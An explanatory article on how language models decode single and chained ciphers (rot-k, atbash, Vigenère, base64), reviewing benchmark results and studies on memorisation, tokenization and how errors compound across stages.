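# Chained ciphers and other multi-step symbol manipulation in language models: how errors compound

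## Ciphers, encodings and how a language model generates text

A chained cipher is a message enciphered two or more times, so a reader must undo each transformation in turn to recover it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do the same kind of work whenever a task requires several exact operations on a string of symbols, such as decoding a message or inserting, sorting and reversing the items of a list. Each operation takes the previous result as its input, so one wrong letter early on usually spoils the final answer, even if every later step is correct. Researchers study how fast accuracy falls as the chain grows, and how much of the work a model can do without writing anything down.

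A *stage* is one complete transformation of the string, such as writing it backwards. A *step* is one basic operation within a task, such as replacing one letter. The readable message is the *plaintext*, and encoding turns it into *ciphertext*.

### Ciphers and encodings

A substitution cipher replaces the letters of a message and leaves their order alone. In the simplest kind, every letter of the alphabet has one fixed replacement, and no two letters share the same one. Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *RASHID*, disguise real languages in this way to test how models cope with unfamiliar ones. They write the rule as a permutation χ of the alphabet, which acts on a string one character at a time:

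χ(c₁c₂…cₙ) = χ(c₁)χ(c₂)…χ(cₙ)

Because no two letters collide, anyone who has the table can run it backwards.

A single number, k, defines a shift cipher, so it needs no table. With the letters numbered from A = 0 to Z = 25, rot-k replaces letter x with (x + k) mod 26, where "mod 26" means that the count returns to A after Z. Decoding subtracts k instead. Rot-3 is the Caesar cipher. Rot-13 is the common one online, where forum users hide spoilers and puzzle solutions with it, as Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy note in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024). Atbash reverses the alphabet, so letter x becomes 25 − x, and applying it again restores the message. The Vigenère cipher changes the shift from one position to the next according to a keyword. With the key DOG, the shifts are 3, 14 and 6, repeating, so the same plaintext letter can become different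 ciphertext letters in different places.

Transposition ciphers rearrange a message's letters instead of replacing them. Reversal is the simplest example. In a rail fence cipher, the sender writes the message in a zigzag across two or more rows, called rails, and then reads off each row in turn.

Base64 and Morse code are encodings rather than ciphers. They put data into a form that some channel can carry, and they have no secret key. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) sets out Base64 as an internet standard. Base64 works on three bytes at a time. A byte is eight binary digits, or bits, and an ordinary English letter takes up one byte. The encoder splits the 24 bits into four groups of six, reads each group as a number from 0 to 63, and looks that number up in a list of 64 printable characters. The output is a third longer than the input, and the bits of the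 second letter in each group of three are split between two output characters, so letters no longer match up one to one. Morse code keeps the letters separate but gives them patterns of different lengths. In the International Telecommunication Union's *International Morse code* (2004), T is a single dash and C takes four signals.

| Transformation | Rule | CAT becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Shift cipher, rot-3 | Move each letter three places forward | FDW |
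| Atbash | Swap A with Z, B with Y, and so on | XZG |
| Vigenère, key DOG | Shift by 3, 14 and 6 places in turn | FOZ |
| Reversal | Write the string backwards | TAC |
| Rail fence, two rails | Write in a zigzag, read row by row | CTA |
| Base64 | Regroup the bits in sixes and look them up | Q0FU |
| Morse code | Replace each letter with dots and dashes | -.-. .- - |

### Decoding and codebreaking

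Decoding a message means applying a known rule and key. Codebreaking starts from the ciphertext alone, or a few examples, and can be far harder because the rule must be worked out first. A shift cipher has only 25 keys worth trying, but the 26 letters of English allow 26! substitution tables, roughly 4 × 10²⁶. Bafna and colleagues point out that breaking a substitution cipher takes expertise, a good deal of ciphertext and the intention to break it.

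Cipher benchmarks test finding the rule and applying it in different proportions, which makes their scores easy to misread. In *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) showed 18 models three plaintext–ciphertext pairs and asked them to decipher a new message, without naming the cipher. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, deciphered 45% of the messages exactly. When the team repeated the test and named the algorithm, the score of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason at length, rose by about 32 points, while Claude's rose by about 5. This suggests that a large part of DeepSeek-R1's trouble had been in finding the rule. The models still had to find any key themselves in the second test, so it did not measure decoding alone.

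*KOR-Bench* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to it. The benchmark gives 25 cipher rules in full, averaging about 2,400 characters each, with ten problems per rule. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 83% of these problems and GPT-4o solved 43%. The two benchmarks' scores aren't directly comparable, since the ciphers and messages differ, and companies have long since replaced all of these models. But only a test that supplies the rules shows whether a model can carry out a procedure it has been given, and long chains of stages raise that question rather than whether it can break codes.

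### CAT, three stages deep

Rot-3 turns CAT into FDW. Reversal turns FDW into WDF, and base64 turns WDF into V0RG, whose second character is a zero. A reader who knows all three rules starts from V0RG and takes the stages off in the opposite order:

1. Undo base64: V0RG becomes WDF. In the base64 list V is 21, zero is 52, R is 17 and G is 6. As six-bit numbers these are 010101, 110100, 010001 and 000110. Joined up and cut into bytes, they read 01010111, 01000100 and 01000110, which are 87, 68 and 70, the standard computer codes for W, D and F.
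2. Undo the reversal: WDF becomes FDW.
3. Undo rot-3: FDW becomes CAT, because F goes back to C, D to A and W to T.

The intermediate strings, WDF and FDW, appear in neither the question nor the answer. Base64 must be decoded first, but the reversal and the shift can be undone in either order here, since a shift treats every position alike. Shifting WDF back gives TAC, and reversing TAC gives CAT. The chain has three stages but many more steps. The shift alone takes three, one for each letter, and base64 takes four look-ups before any regrouping of bits.

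### Tokens and the forward pass

A person would do all this letter by letter, but a language model reads and writes *tokens*, pieces of text that are often several letters long. OpenAI estimates that an English token averages about four characters, or three quarters of a word. How text is divided depends on spelling, capitals and the surrounding text, so "red" and "Red" can be different tokens, and "red" with a space before it can be a third. Prabhakar and colleagues built their test words by joining a three-letter token to a four-letter one, which produced both real words such as *mariner* (mar + iner) and nonsense such as *xcbrouw*. A model writes *mariner* as two units rather than seven letters, which complicates any rule that works on single letters.

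A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given all the tokens so far. LMU's course page *Introduction to Large Language Models* writes this as P(wₙ | w₁, w₂, …, wₙ₋₁), where wₙ is the next token. Each run of the network that produces these probabilities is called a *forward pass*. The network first turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises the lists in turn, with each layer using what the layer below computed for the same token and the tokens before it. These lists are the network's *internal activations*. After the top layer, the network converts the last token's list into probabilities, and the software picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by the probabilities.

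That token then joins the end of the text, and the next pass begins. Wollowski's (2024) lecture slides, *Large Language Models*, describe the same loop, in which each new token becomes part of the prefix for the next. A long answer takes hundreds or thousands of passes.

### Where an intermediate result can live

A model that starts from V0RG and undoes the stages one by one needs WDF before it can get FDW. It might hold WDF only in its internal activations, as a pattern of numbers that stands for those three letters, and then write CAT straight away. This is *unwritten computation*, because WDF never appears in the output. Later passes can use the activations from earlier tokens. Within a pass, though, results move only upwards through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations can depend on one another before the model produces the next token.

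The model can also write WDF down. The letters then become part of the input to every later pass, so every layer, including the lowest, can use a result that took the whole stack of layers to compute. However, the text holds only the token that the software picked, without the probabilities behind it. If the network gave W a probability of 60% and another letter 40%, and the software picked W, the text contains only W.

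A *chain of thought* is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. In their standard prompt, Prabhakar and colleagues explain rot-13, give one example ("fgnl" decodes to "stay") and ask the model to decode a new word. In a second prompt, they add the working for the example (f to s, g to t, n to a, l to y) and ask the model to decode the new word one letter at a time. GPT-4 did far better with the second prompt.

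Many newer models write such steps without a special prompt. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which the company had trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to produce a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI showed users a summary and hid the raw text, partly for competitive reasons and partly so that it could monitor the unaltered text. The hidden text still counts as written computation, because the model outputs the tokens and reads them back.

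OpenAI published one raw chain of thought on a cipher, in which o1-preview first worked out the rule and then decoded a message. The model had one worked example and a new ciphertext. After several false starts, it found that each pair of letters stands for the letter halfway between them in the alphabet. For example, o is letter 15 and y is letter 25, so their average is 20, or T. It then applied the rule pair by pair and got the sentence "There are three R's in strawberry". Near the end, it miscounted a 20-letter ciphertext word as 22 letters, expected eleven pairs and tried several times to make the letters fit. It then wrote the letters out in a numbered column, counted 20 and finished the word.

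### Why researchers use such tasks

A short program can decode base64 perfectly, so researchers can use it to mark a model's answers without human judgement. Prabhakar and colleagues chose shift ciphers partly because they can be marked the same way, and partly because each letter is a separate step, which shows exactly where a decoding went wrong. The usual score is all or nothing. Li and colleagues count a message as correct only if every character matches, but they also report a similarity score based on Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into the other. A model that gets 99 letters of 100 right scores zero on the first measure and nearly full marks on the second.

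An exact check depends on a correct answer key. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), which includes cipher tasks at three levels of difficulty, gives an example in which NWTPYE under a shift of 11 decodes to CIPHER, but the correct answer is CLIENT. Another example has KFPQA standing for HELLO in a substitution cipher, which is impossible because the two Ls would have to share one ciphertext letter. These errors may be confined to the paper's text, but they are a good reason to have a program produce the answers as well as check them.

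Researchers can also adjust the amount of work by lengthening the word, adding a stage or, with a shift cipher, raising k so that each letter moves further. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 100 task generators with settings of this kind. In one of its experiments, a small model learned to spell words backwards, starting with three-letter words and moving on to longer ones whenever its performance passed 70%. It ended up better, even on the longest words, than a model trained on all lengths from the start. *Reasoning Core* (2026) reduces each generator's settings to a single number that controls, for example, the length of a plan or the depth of a proof.

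A generator can produce endless new problems, so a model cannot simply have seen the answers in its training data. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a nearly infinite supply of problems, but its results are generally averages over 20 problems per setting. At a true accuracy of 50%, a sample of that size has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so small differences between two settings mean little. A model can also still have memorized the rules, although Stojanovski and colleagues write that generated problems remove the worry about memorization altogether. Rot-13 is far more common in web text than any other shift, so a model given a new word in rot-13 is still working with a familiar rule.

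## Why a single stage can already fail

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 decoded a sentence from rot-13 without a mistake but failed on the same sentence in rot-12. The plaintext was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." From the rot-12 version, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The two shifts differ by one place in the alphabet and take a program the same amount of work, but rot-13 is over 100 times more common in internet text.

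The first four words of GPT-4's wrong answer have the right lengths, and one of them, "not", is correct. The spaces in the ciphertext show how long each word is, and GPT-4 seems to have begun choosing likely English words to fit those lengths.

Such errors are more likely when the rule is rare, the plaintext is unlikely, each letter takes a lot of work, or the tokens hide the letters.

### Familiar rules and likely answers

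McCoy and colleagues argued that a language model trained to predict the next word of internet text should do better when a task is common in that text and when the correct answer is a likely sequence of words. They expected this even for tasks with only one right answer, where probability should not matter. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven such tasks. GPT-4 (the June 2023 version, which has no reasoning mode) decoded a simple cipher with 51% accuracy when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When it had to reverse the order of words, its accuracy was 97% for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones. The likelihood of the input mattered less. When encoding sentences into rot-13, GPT-4 got 21% of the likely ones right and 11% of the unlikely ones.

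Scores were also lower on rare versions of a task. In Pig Latin, a word game that moves the start of each word to its end and adds a syllable, GPT-4 scored 42% with the most common version of the rules and 23% with a rare one. In arithmetic, GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

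A model that does well on a familiar cipher may know the 26 letter pairs, or it may have memorized the enciphered forms of common words. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) reports a December 2024 test that helps distinguish the two. GPT-4o was given 25 texts made of real English words and 25 made of nonsense words, at several shifts. GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, but when the prompt left the format open, it wrote out the letter substitutions before answering.

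| Decoding by GPT-4o, steps written out | Rot-3 | Rot-6 | Rot-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |

With real words, the familiar rot-3 was clearly the easiest. That advantage disappeared with nonsense words, although the letter pairs were the same. The nonsense scores represent 7, 10 and 8 texts out of 25, so the differences between them could easily be chance. Musawi and Lu suggest that GPT-4o had memorized how certain English words look in rot-3. A model can also repair slips by guessing a likely word, but that should help at every shift, so it does not explain why real words gained the most at rot-3.

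Base64 offers a similar shortcut. Any text that begins with "The" begins with VGhl in base64, so a model can learn VGhl as a unit without regrouping the bits. The shortcut fails on a random string, such as a password.

Reasoning models can fail on nonsense in a different way. Musawi and Lu also tested QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, on the nonsense texts, and it decoded none of them. Its chain of thought contained repeated objections that the result was not English, and the model often reached the length limit without giving an answer.

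Small models favour certain shifts even when the text gives no evidence for them. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) showed three small models random strings, which fit every shift equally well, and asked which shift from 0 to 25 had produced each one. They then, in effect, averaged the probability each model gave to each shift over many strings, on a logarithmic scale. Google's Gemma 3 models, with 1 and 4 billion parameters, concentrated on a few low shifts. The larger one strongly favoured a single shift, which Cheng and colleagues think might reflect the Caesar cipher's shift of 3. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B spread its probability more evenly. The task was to guess a rule rather than apply one, and low numbers are common answers to many kinds of questions, so part of the preference may have nothing to do with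 ciphers.

### Seven-letter words at 25 shifts

The most common shifts, apart from 13, are also small. Rot-1 and rot-3 turn up in tutorials, and they would be easy anyway for a model that counts along the alphabet. Prabhakar and colleagues designed their experiment to separate these influences. They used GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, to measure how likely each of their seven-letter test words was:

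log P(word) = log P(The word is "WORD") − log P(The word is ")

The closing quotation mark counts as part of the word because it shows that the word has ended. The words fall into five groups, from common real words down to nonsense. A hundred words from each group, at every shift from 1 to 25, make 12,500 problems.

They ran GPT-4 (June 2023), Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) and Llama 3.1 405B (2024). None of these is a reasoning model, so the written steps came from the prompt. The three showed similar trends, and the detailed analysis concerns GPT-4. It did the task in four ways:

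- **Answer only.** GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts.
- **One letter at a time.** It averaged 32%. All seven letters have to be right, and even 85% accuracy on each would leave only about a third of the words intact.
- **Letters turned into numbers.** The prompt listed each letter's position in the alphabet, and GPT-4 did the arithmetic and converted the result back into a letter. It did better than with letters alone but was still far from perfect.
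- **Numbers only.** The message and the answer were both sequences of numbers, with the same arithmetic in between. GPT-4 was nearly perfect.

The last result shows that arithmetic explains little of the failure. It doesn't show which of the other causes is responsible, because a task in numbers removes several at once. Such a task has no letters to extract from tokens, no well-known cipher to recall, and no answer that looks more like a word than another.

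GPT-4 needed to write the letters down. When Prabhakar and colleagues told it to follow the same steps but print an asterisk in place of each letter, accuracy fell to about the level of the answer-only prompt. Telling it to think of the correct letter without writing it made no difference. Mistakes in the worked example did little harm. The example seems to have served mainly as a format to follow, while GPT-4 could use the letters it had written to produce the final word.

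### Distance along the alphabet

A model that applied the rule perfectly would score 100% at every shift. GPT-4's accuracy with written steps fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, jumped at 13, and rose again between 20 and 25. Prabhakar and colleagues explain the two slopes by supposing that GPT-4 moves along the alphabet in whichever direction is shorter. To decode rot-25, it can go back 25 places or forward one. The work per letter at shift k is then

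min(k, 26 − k)

and if every place moved carries some risk of a slip, accuracy should be lowest in the middle. By this count 13 is the hardest shift of all, since both directions take 13 places. GPT-4 nevertheless did best there, which is strong evidence of memorization. At rot-1 or rot-3, a high score could come from familiarity or from the short distance, but at rot-13 only familiarity can explain it.

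At shifts of 20 to 23, GPT-4's wrong letters often came from moving the right distance in the wrong direction, which supports the idea that it can decode in either direction. In rot-22, for example, T becomes P, and getting back to T means moving 22 places backward or 4 forward. Moving forward takes fewer steps, but a model that moves 4 places backward by mistake gets L.

The chain of thought has only one line per letter and does not show this counting, so the evidence for it is indirect. GPT-4 might instead recall each letter pair, less reliably for rare shifts, but that would not so easily explain why accuracy recovers towards rot-25.

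Prabhakar and colleagues tested the separate influences with a logistic regression, a standard way to relate a yes-or-no outcome to several factors at once. If P is the probability that GPT-4 decodes a word correctly, the model is

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁·input + β₂·output + β₃·frequency + β₄·k + β₅·min(k, 26 − k)

Here "input" and "output" are the log-probabilities of the ciphertext and the plaintext, and "frequency" is how often the shift occurs in C4, a large public collection of web text that stands in for GPT-4's undisclosed training data. Each β measures the effect of one factor with the others held fixed. Every factor except the likelihood of the ciphertext had a statistically significant effect (p < 10⁻¹⁵). Likely plaintexts, common shifts and short distances therefore each seem to help independently of the other factors.

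Those p-values probably overstate the certainty. The same words appear at all 25 shifts, so the 12,500 results are not independent. Only a few shifts are common enough to reveal an effect of frequency, and rot-13 is by far the most important of them.

How the software picks tokens also matters. In one rot-13 comparison, GPT-4 scored 30% when the software always took the most likely token and 0.33% when it drew tokens at random according to their probabilities. GPT-4 must often have given wrong letters a substantial probability, even when the right letter was the most likely.

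Shifts that run past the end of the alphabet need extra care. For example, decoding C from rot-10 means counting back through A to Z and on to S. In *Strategy-Induct* (2026), a method for generating task instructions improved decoding most at the less common shifts, possibly because the instructions told the models how to handle this wrap-around. GPT-4o got worse at rot-10, though, while Llama 3.1 405B improved.

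### Right letters, wrong word

The letters that GPT-4 wrote out one by one did not always match the whole word that it gave at the end. A model that has correctly written S, T, A and Z may finish with STAY, because STAY is a word and STAZ is not. The same habit can rescue a model that wrote Z by mistake. Prabhakar and colleagues counted both cases for the most and least likely groups of words, with 100 words in each column:

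| Separate letters → final word | Rot-4, likely words | Rot-4, unlikely words | Rot-13, likely words | Rot-13, unlikely words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 19 | 7 | 15 | 7 |
| Right → wrong | 7 | 14 | 1 | 9 |
| Wrong → right | 34 | 1 | 55 | 19 |
| Wrong → wrong | 40 | 78 | 29 | 65 |
| Final word right, total | 53 | 8 | 70 | 26 |

The paper's best-known result comes from comparing the two rot-13 columns. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 26% when the answer was unlikely to 70% when it was likely. In both columns, GPT-4 got all the separate letters right for only 16 words out of 100, so almost all of the gap arose on the last line. There, GPT-4 turned 55 faulty sets of letters into the correct word when the word was likely and 19 when it was not.

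At rot-4, GPT-4 rescued 34 likely words but only one unlikely word. It also gave wrong answers for 14 of the 21 unlikely words whose letters it had decoded correctly. Word likelihood can't explain the 19 unlikely words it rescued at rot-13. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 could also decode rot-13 directly from memory, and could use this to correct the letters it had written.

They also write that GPT-4's final answers were generally less accurate than its separate letters would have been if simply joined together. In this table, however, the final answers were more accurate in three of the four columns. The model's tendency to produce likely words can help or hurt, depending on the word and the shift. In a chained cipher it should mostly hurt until the last stage, because the intermediate strings are usually nonsense.

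With longer messages, models replace whole words. In the CipherBank tests of Li and colleagues, models often wrote a synonym of the correct word, apparently because they had decoded part of the text and inferred the rest from its meaning. To test this, Li and colleagues added noise to the 40 most predictable messages. The score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024, no reasoning mode) fell from 59% to 25%, and that of o1-mini (September 2024, a reasoning model) fell from 24% to 6%. Noise may make a message harder in other ways too, but a drop of this size is what one would expect if the models had guessed many of their correct answers.

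### Letters inside tokens

A language model first represents each token as a list of numbers, its *embedding*, which does not normally have the token's spelling built in. The model has to learn from its training text that *mar* consists of m, a and r. To decode a word, it must recover the letters of the ciphertext tokens, replace each one, and then find the tokens that spell the result. Enciphered text is hard because web text contains so little of it, so a model has few chances to learn how its fragments are spelled.

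The results on seven-letter words can't tell us how much tokenization lowers accuracy, because Prabhakar and colleagues gave every answer exactly two tokens to keep tokenization from distorting their comparisons. The ciphertext's division into tokens can still vary, since its letters change with each shift.

Musawi and Lu came closer to isolating the problem by showing that GPT-4o could produce the correct rule for a cipher but not reliably apply it. In one version of their test, GPT-4o had to print a table of letter substitutions before the answer. The substitutions were all correct, but it got only 10% of the real-word texts right at rot-6 and 2% at rot-9, with encoding and decoding combined. When they asked for a Python function instead, every function worked, but GPT-4o's own answers were no better than with the other prompts. Adding fifty solved examples to the prompt, which together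 covered every letter of the alphabet, hardly improved its scores.

A small experiment with DeepSeek-R1 shows what such errors look like. In February 2025, with reasoning on, Musawi and Lu asked it five times to encode "rakibo zlmqwe" in rot-3. The correct answer is "udnler coptzh". Ignoring capitals, the five answers were:

1. udnler copthz
2. udnler copszh
3. udnelr coptzh
4. udnler copthz
5. udnelr coptzh

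Four of the five contain all the right letters, with two neighbours swapped. According to Musawi and Lu, the model had produced correct intermediate steps before these wrong answers. Swapped neighbours would be expected if the model has trouble joining letters into tokens, because an error in the shift would produce a wrong letter, as in the second answer. However, five attempts at one string are too few to confirm this explanation.

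Another way to test the role of tokens is to give the model the letters in each one, as *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) does by including them in the embeddings. With this change, models of several sizes improved on standard benchmarks, most of which have no obvious connection with spelling. Ordinary embeddings therefore seem to leave out useful information about spelling, but these results do not show how much adding it would help with ciphers.

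### Scores in 2025 and 2026

CipherBank, published in April 2025, used messages of 134 characters on average. Its scores by cipher, for three of the strongest models, show how unevenly they performed:

| Messages deciphered exactly | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), no reasoning mode | o1 (December 2024), reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 (2025), reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-13 | 83% | 60% | 73% |
| Atbash | 75% | 79% | 59% |
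| Reversal | 64% | 15% | 11% |
| Swapping neighbouring characters | 7% | 32% | 0.4% |
| Vigenère | 2% | 7% | 0.4% |

The low Vigenère scores are unsurprising, since the models had to work out a keyword from three examples. The reversal results are more informative because the rule is very simple. Li and colleagues put reversal in their easiest category, together with rot-13, but o1 and DeepSeek-R1 did far worse on it than on either substitution cipher. Tokenization may be part of the reason, since reversing a text means splitting every token into letters and putting them together in new combinations. Li and colleagues also found that reasoning models sometimes overanalysed simple tasks and settled on a wrong rule.

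Most models scored lower on long messages, which averaged 182 characters, than on short ones, which averaged 70. Scores fell from 34% to 17% for o1-mini and from 48% to 34% for o1, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's barely changed, from 49% to 48%. If Claude's failures had been random slips, its score should have dropped on long messages, which give more chances for error. Its failures probably came more from ciphers it could not work out at all.

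Gross, Kaya and colleagues (2025) measured models' accuracy on ten ciphers in *Demystifying Cipher-Following in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis*, as groundwork for studying the models' internal activations. For each cipher, a model had to encode 15 common English words, such as *water* and *machine*, once from the word itself and once from a short definition. The prompt included two or three examples and told the model not to think, although the paper does not report GPT-5's reasoning setting.

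| Correct out of 30 | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 3 8B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-13 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Caesar (rot-3) | 0 | 0 | 12 | 30 |
| Atbash | 0 | 0 | 6 | 30 |
| Vigenère | 0 | 0 | 2 | 30 |
| Rail fence | 2 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Pig Latin | 6 | 13 | 8 | 29 |
| Leetspeak (*water* as *w4t3r*) | 12 | 24 | 13 | 30 |
| Morse code | 0 | 0 | 7 | 30 |
| Binary | 0 | 0 | 7 | 30 |
| Base64 | 0 | 16 | 1 | 30 |

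GPT-5 made one mistake in 300 attempts. The three open models, which have 8 to 9 billion parameters, got 20, 53 and 66 right. They did best on leetspeak, which leaves most of a word intact. Many of Llama's and Gemma's zero scores include near misses, with one or two wrong characters. Gemma got 16 right in base64 but none in rot-13 or Morse code, possibly because it had memorized the base64 forms of some of these words, which are all short and very common. Using such words also makes the test easy. Each is a single token and none is nonsense, so GPT-5's near-perfect score does not rule out the weaknesses that Prabhakar and colleagues found with unlikely words.

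*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, does include awkward words. It tests current models up to once a day on ten cipher problems, among other tasks. The prompt states the rule, and the model must decode one word without tools. Some problems use atbash, while others multiply each letter's number before shifting it, or change the shift from one position to the next. Some plaintexts may contain deliberate spelling mistakes, to catch models that write the likely word instead of the actual plaintext.

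Between 17 and 31 August 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 100%, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro 99%, GPT-5.6 Sol 95%, Kimi K3 91% and Claude Opus 5 85%. The paper does not state the models' reasoning settings, but it attributes the large differences in output length to chain-of-thought reasoning. The scores are averages over repeated runs of the same ten problems, and some models ran only weekly or every two weeks, so gaps of a few points mean little.

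Claude Fable 5's score of 15% on the ciphers may understate its ability. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues marked an answer wrong if it came with any extra text, and they report that Anthropic's models frequently added their reasoning despite the instruction not to. This may also have lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score, which was 2%. It is less likely to explain the 11% scored by GPT-5.4 Mini, a small OpenAI model. That model averaged fewer than 1,000 output tokens per answer across the whole benchmark, while Command A+, from the Canadian company Cohere, averaged more than 10,000 and scored 84% on the ciphers. Output length doesn't fully explain the scores, however, because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about as much as Haiku did.

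## What changes when stages are chained

Rot-5 followed by rot-11 is the same as rot-16, so a single shift decodes a message that has been through both. The number of stages in a chain can therefore be larger than the number of steps a model has to carry out.

### Which stages collapse

Any two shifts combine in this way. Rot-a followed by rot-b is rot-(a + b), counting mod 26, so two rounds of rot-13 leave a message unchanged. Other fixed letter substitutions combine too. If the first table turns letter x into f(x) and the second applies g, x becomes g(f(x)). Computing g(f(x)) for all 26 letters gives a single table that replaces both, and fifty tables can be reduced to one in the same way.

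In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon called two ciphers applied in sequence their *product* and worked out an algebra for such products. Some ciphers are *idempotent*, which means that two rounds with random keys achieve no more than one round with a random key. Simple substitution is idempotent, and so is the Vigenère cipher if the key length stays the same. A Vigenère with the key DOG followed by one with the key CAT is equivalent to a single Vigenère with the key FOZ, because the shifts add up.

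Keys of different lengths also combine, and the length of the new key is the least common multiple of theirs, so keys of three and four letters make a key of twelve. The longer the combined key, the less work combining saves. For a 40-letter message, undoing three Vigenère ciphers one after another takes 120 additions. If all three keys have three letters, combining them first takes 6 additions and applying the result takes 40, or 46 in total. With keys of three, four and five letters, combining the first two takes 12 additions, adding the third at every position in the message takes 40, and applying the result takes another 40, or 92 in total.

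Atbash and rot-3 collapse into one table, but the table depends on which comes first. Atbash turns C into X, and rot-3 then turns X into A. In the opposite order, C becomes F and then U. Stinson's textbook *Cryptography* treats multiplying each letter's number and shifting it as ciphers that commute, but this is true only when all possible keys are considered together. With fixed keys they do not commute, since multiplying by 3 and then adding 5 gives 3x + 5, while adding first gives 3x + 15. A model decoding a particular message has fixed keys, so it has to get the order right.

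A fixed substitution and a reversal give the same result in either order, as in the CAT example, although the combination doesn't reduce to a single cipher of either kind. A reader can do both in one pass by starting at the right-hand end and replacing each letter while copying it. With a Vigenère cipher, the order matters. Encrypting CAT with the key DOG gives FOZ, which reverses to ZOF, but reversing CAT before encrypting it gives WOI.

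Base64 can't be merged with a letter substitution, and changing the order of the two changes the result. The table in the introduction lists Q0FU as the base64 form of CAT. If rot-3 comes first, CAT becomes FDW, whose base64 form is RkRX. Applying rot-3 to the letters of Q0FU instead gives T0IX, which decodes to O, B and an unprintable character. Order also matters when base64 is combined with reversal. TAC in base64 is VEFD, but Q0FU backwards is UF0Q.

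| Two stages | Does one simpler stage replace both? | Does the order matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Rot-5 and rot-11 | Yes, rot-16 | No |
| Atbash and rot-3 | Yes, one letter table | Yes |
| Vigenère with DOG and with CAT | Yes, Vigenère with FOZ | No |
| Rot-3 and reversal | No, but one pass can do both | No |
| Vigenère and reversal | No | Yes |
| Rot-3 and base64 | No | Yes |

Each round of base64 also makes the string longer, so the next stage has more characters to process. A 27-letter message grows to 36 characters, then 48, then 64.

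When the order of two steps doesn't matter, a model can compute their composition through either of two intermediate values, as *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) points out. After V0RG has become WDF, for instance, a model can reach CAT through FDW or through TAC. A researcher who looks only for FDW inside the network may miss a computation that went through TAC.

### Two ways through three substitutions

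Suppose a 40-letter message has been through three letter tables, and a model has the three tables that undo them. Taking each letter through all three takes 120 look-ups. The model can instead combine the tables first, by looking up each of the first table's 26 entries in the second table and the result in the third. That takes 52 look-ups, and decoding the message with the combined table takes 40 more, for a total of 92.

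For n tables and a message of L letters, the two methods take

letter by letter: L × n

combined table first: 26 × (n − 1) + L

The combined table needs fewer look-ups whenever the message is longer than 26 letters, however many tables there are. A model can save more by working out entries only for letters in the message. If the stages are shifts, it can combine the three keys with two additions.

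How much of the message a mistake spoils depends on the method. In the letter-by-letter method, a wrong look-up spoils one letter. A wrong entry in the combined table spoils every occurrence of that entry's letter, but has no effect if the letter isn't in the message. With shifts, a mistake in adding up the keys spoils the whole message.

If every look-up is equally likely to fail, both methods get about the same number of letters wrong on average, because each letter of the answer depends on three look-ups either way. The combined table concentrates the errors in fewer messages, so more messages come out perfect and the faulty ones have more wrong letters. An all-or-nothing score therefore favours the table, while a similarity score such as Levenshtein distance would show little difference.

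This calculation assumes that using a table is as easy as making one. GPT-4o's results in the previous section suggest that using a table is harder, since the model printed correct substitution tables but still decoded most texts wrongly.

### How a mistake spreads

The three-stage message V0RG has a zero as its second character. A model that takes it for the letter O gets 14 instead of 52 from the base64 list, or 001110 instead of 110100 in binary. The bits of the four characters now join up as

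01010100 11100100 01000110

instead of

01010111 01000100 01000110

The first byte has changed from W to T, and the second from D to 228, which is not an English letter and is written here as "?". The third is still F. Undoing the reversal turns T?F into F?T, and undoing rot-3 gives C?Q. One wrong character in the ciphertext has corrupted two of the three letters in the message, although the model carried out the last two stages correctly.

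The damage depends on the character's position in its group of four. The first and last characters each belong to a single byte, so a mistake in either spoils one letter. The middle two each contribute to two bytes, so a mistake in one of them can spoil two letters. In either case the damage stays within the group, as long as the number of characters is right.

A missing character does far more harm. CATDOG in base64 is Q0FURE9H. Without the zero it becomes QFURE9H, and every later character moves into the wrong place in its group. The decoded text is @ and U followed by bytes that are not letters.

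The Vigenère cipher has the same weakness because each letter's shift depends on its position. CATDOG under the key DOG is FOZGCM. If a model drops the O and decodes FZGCM, it gets CLAZY, where only the first letter is right. In rot-3, CATDOG is FDWGRJ, and dropping the second letter leaves FWGRJ, which decodes to CTDOG. The error affects only the missing letter, which a reader can easily guess.

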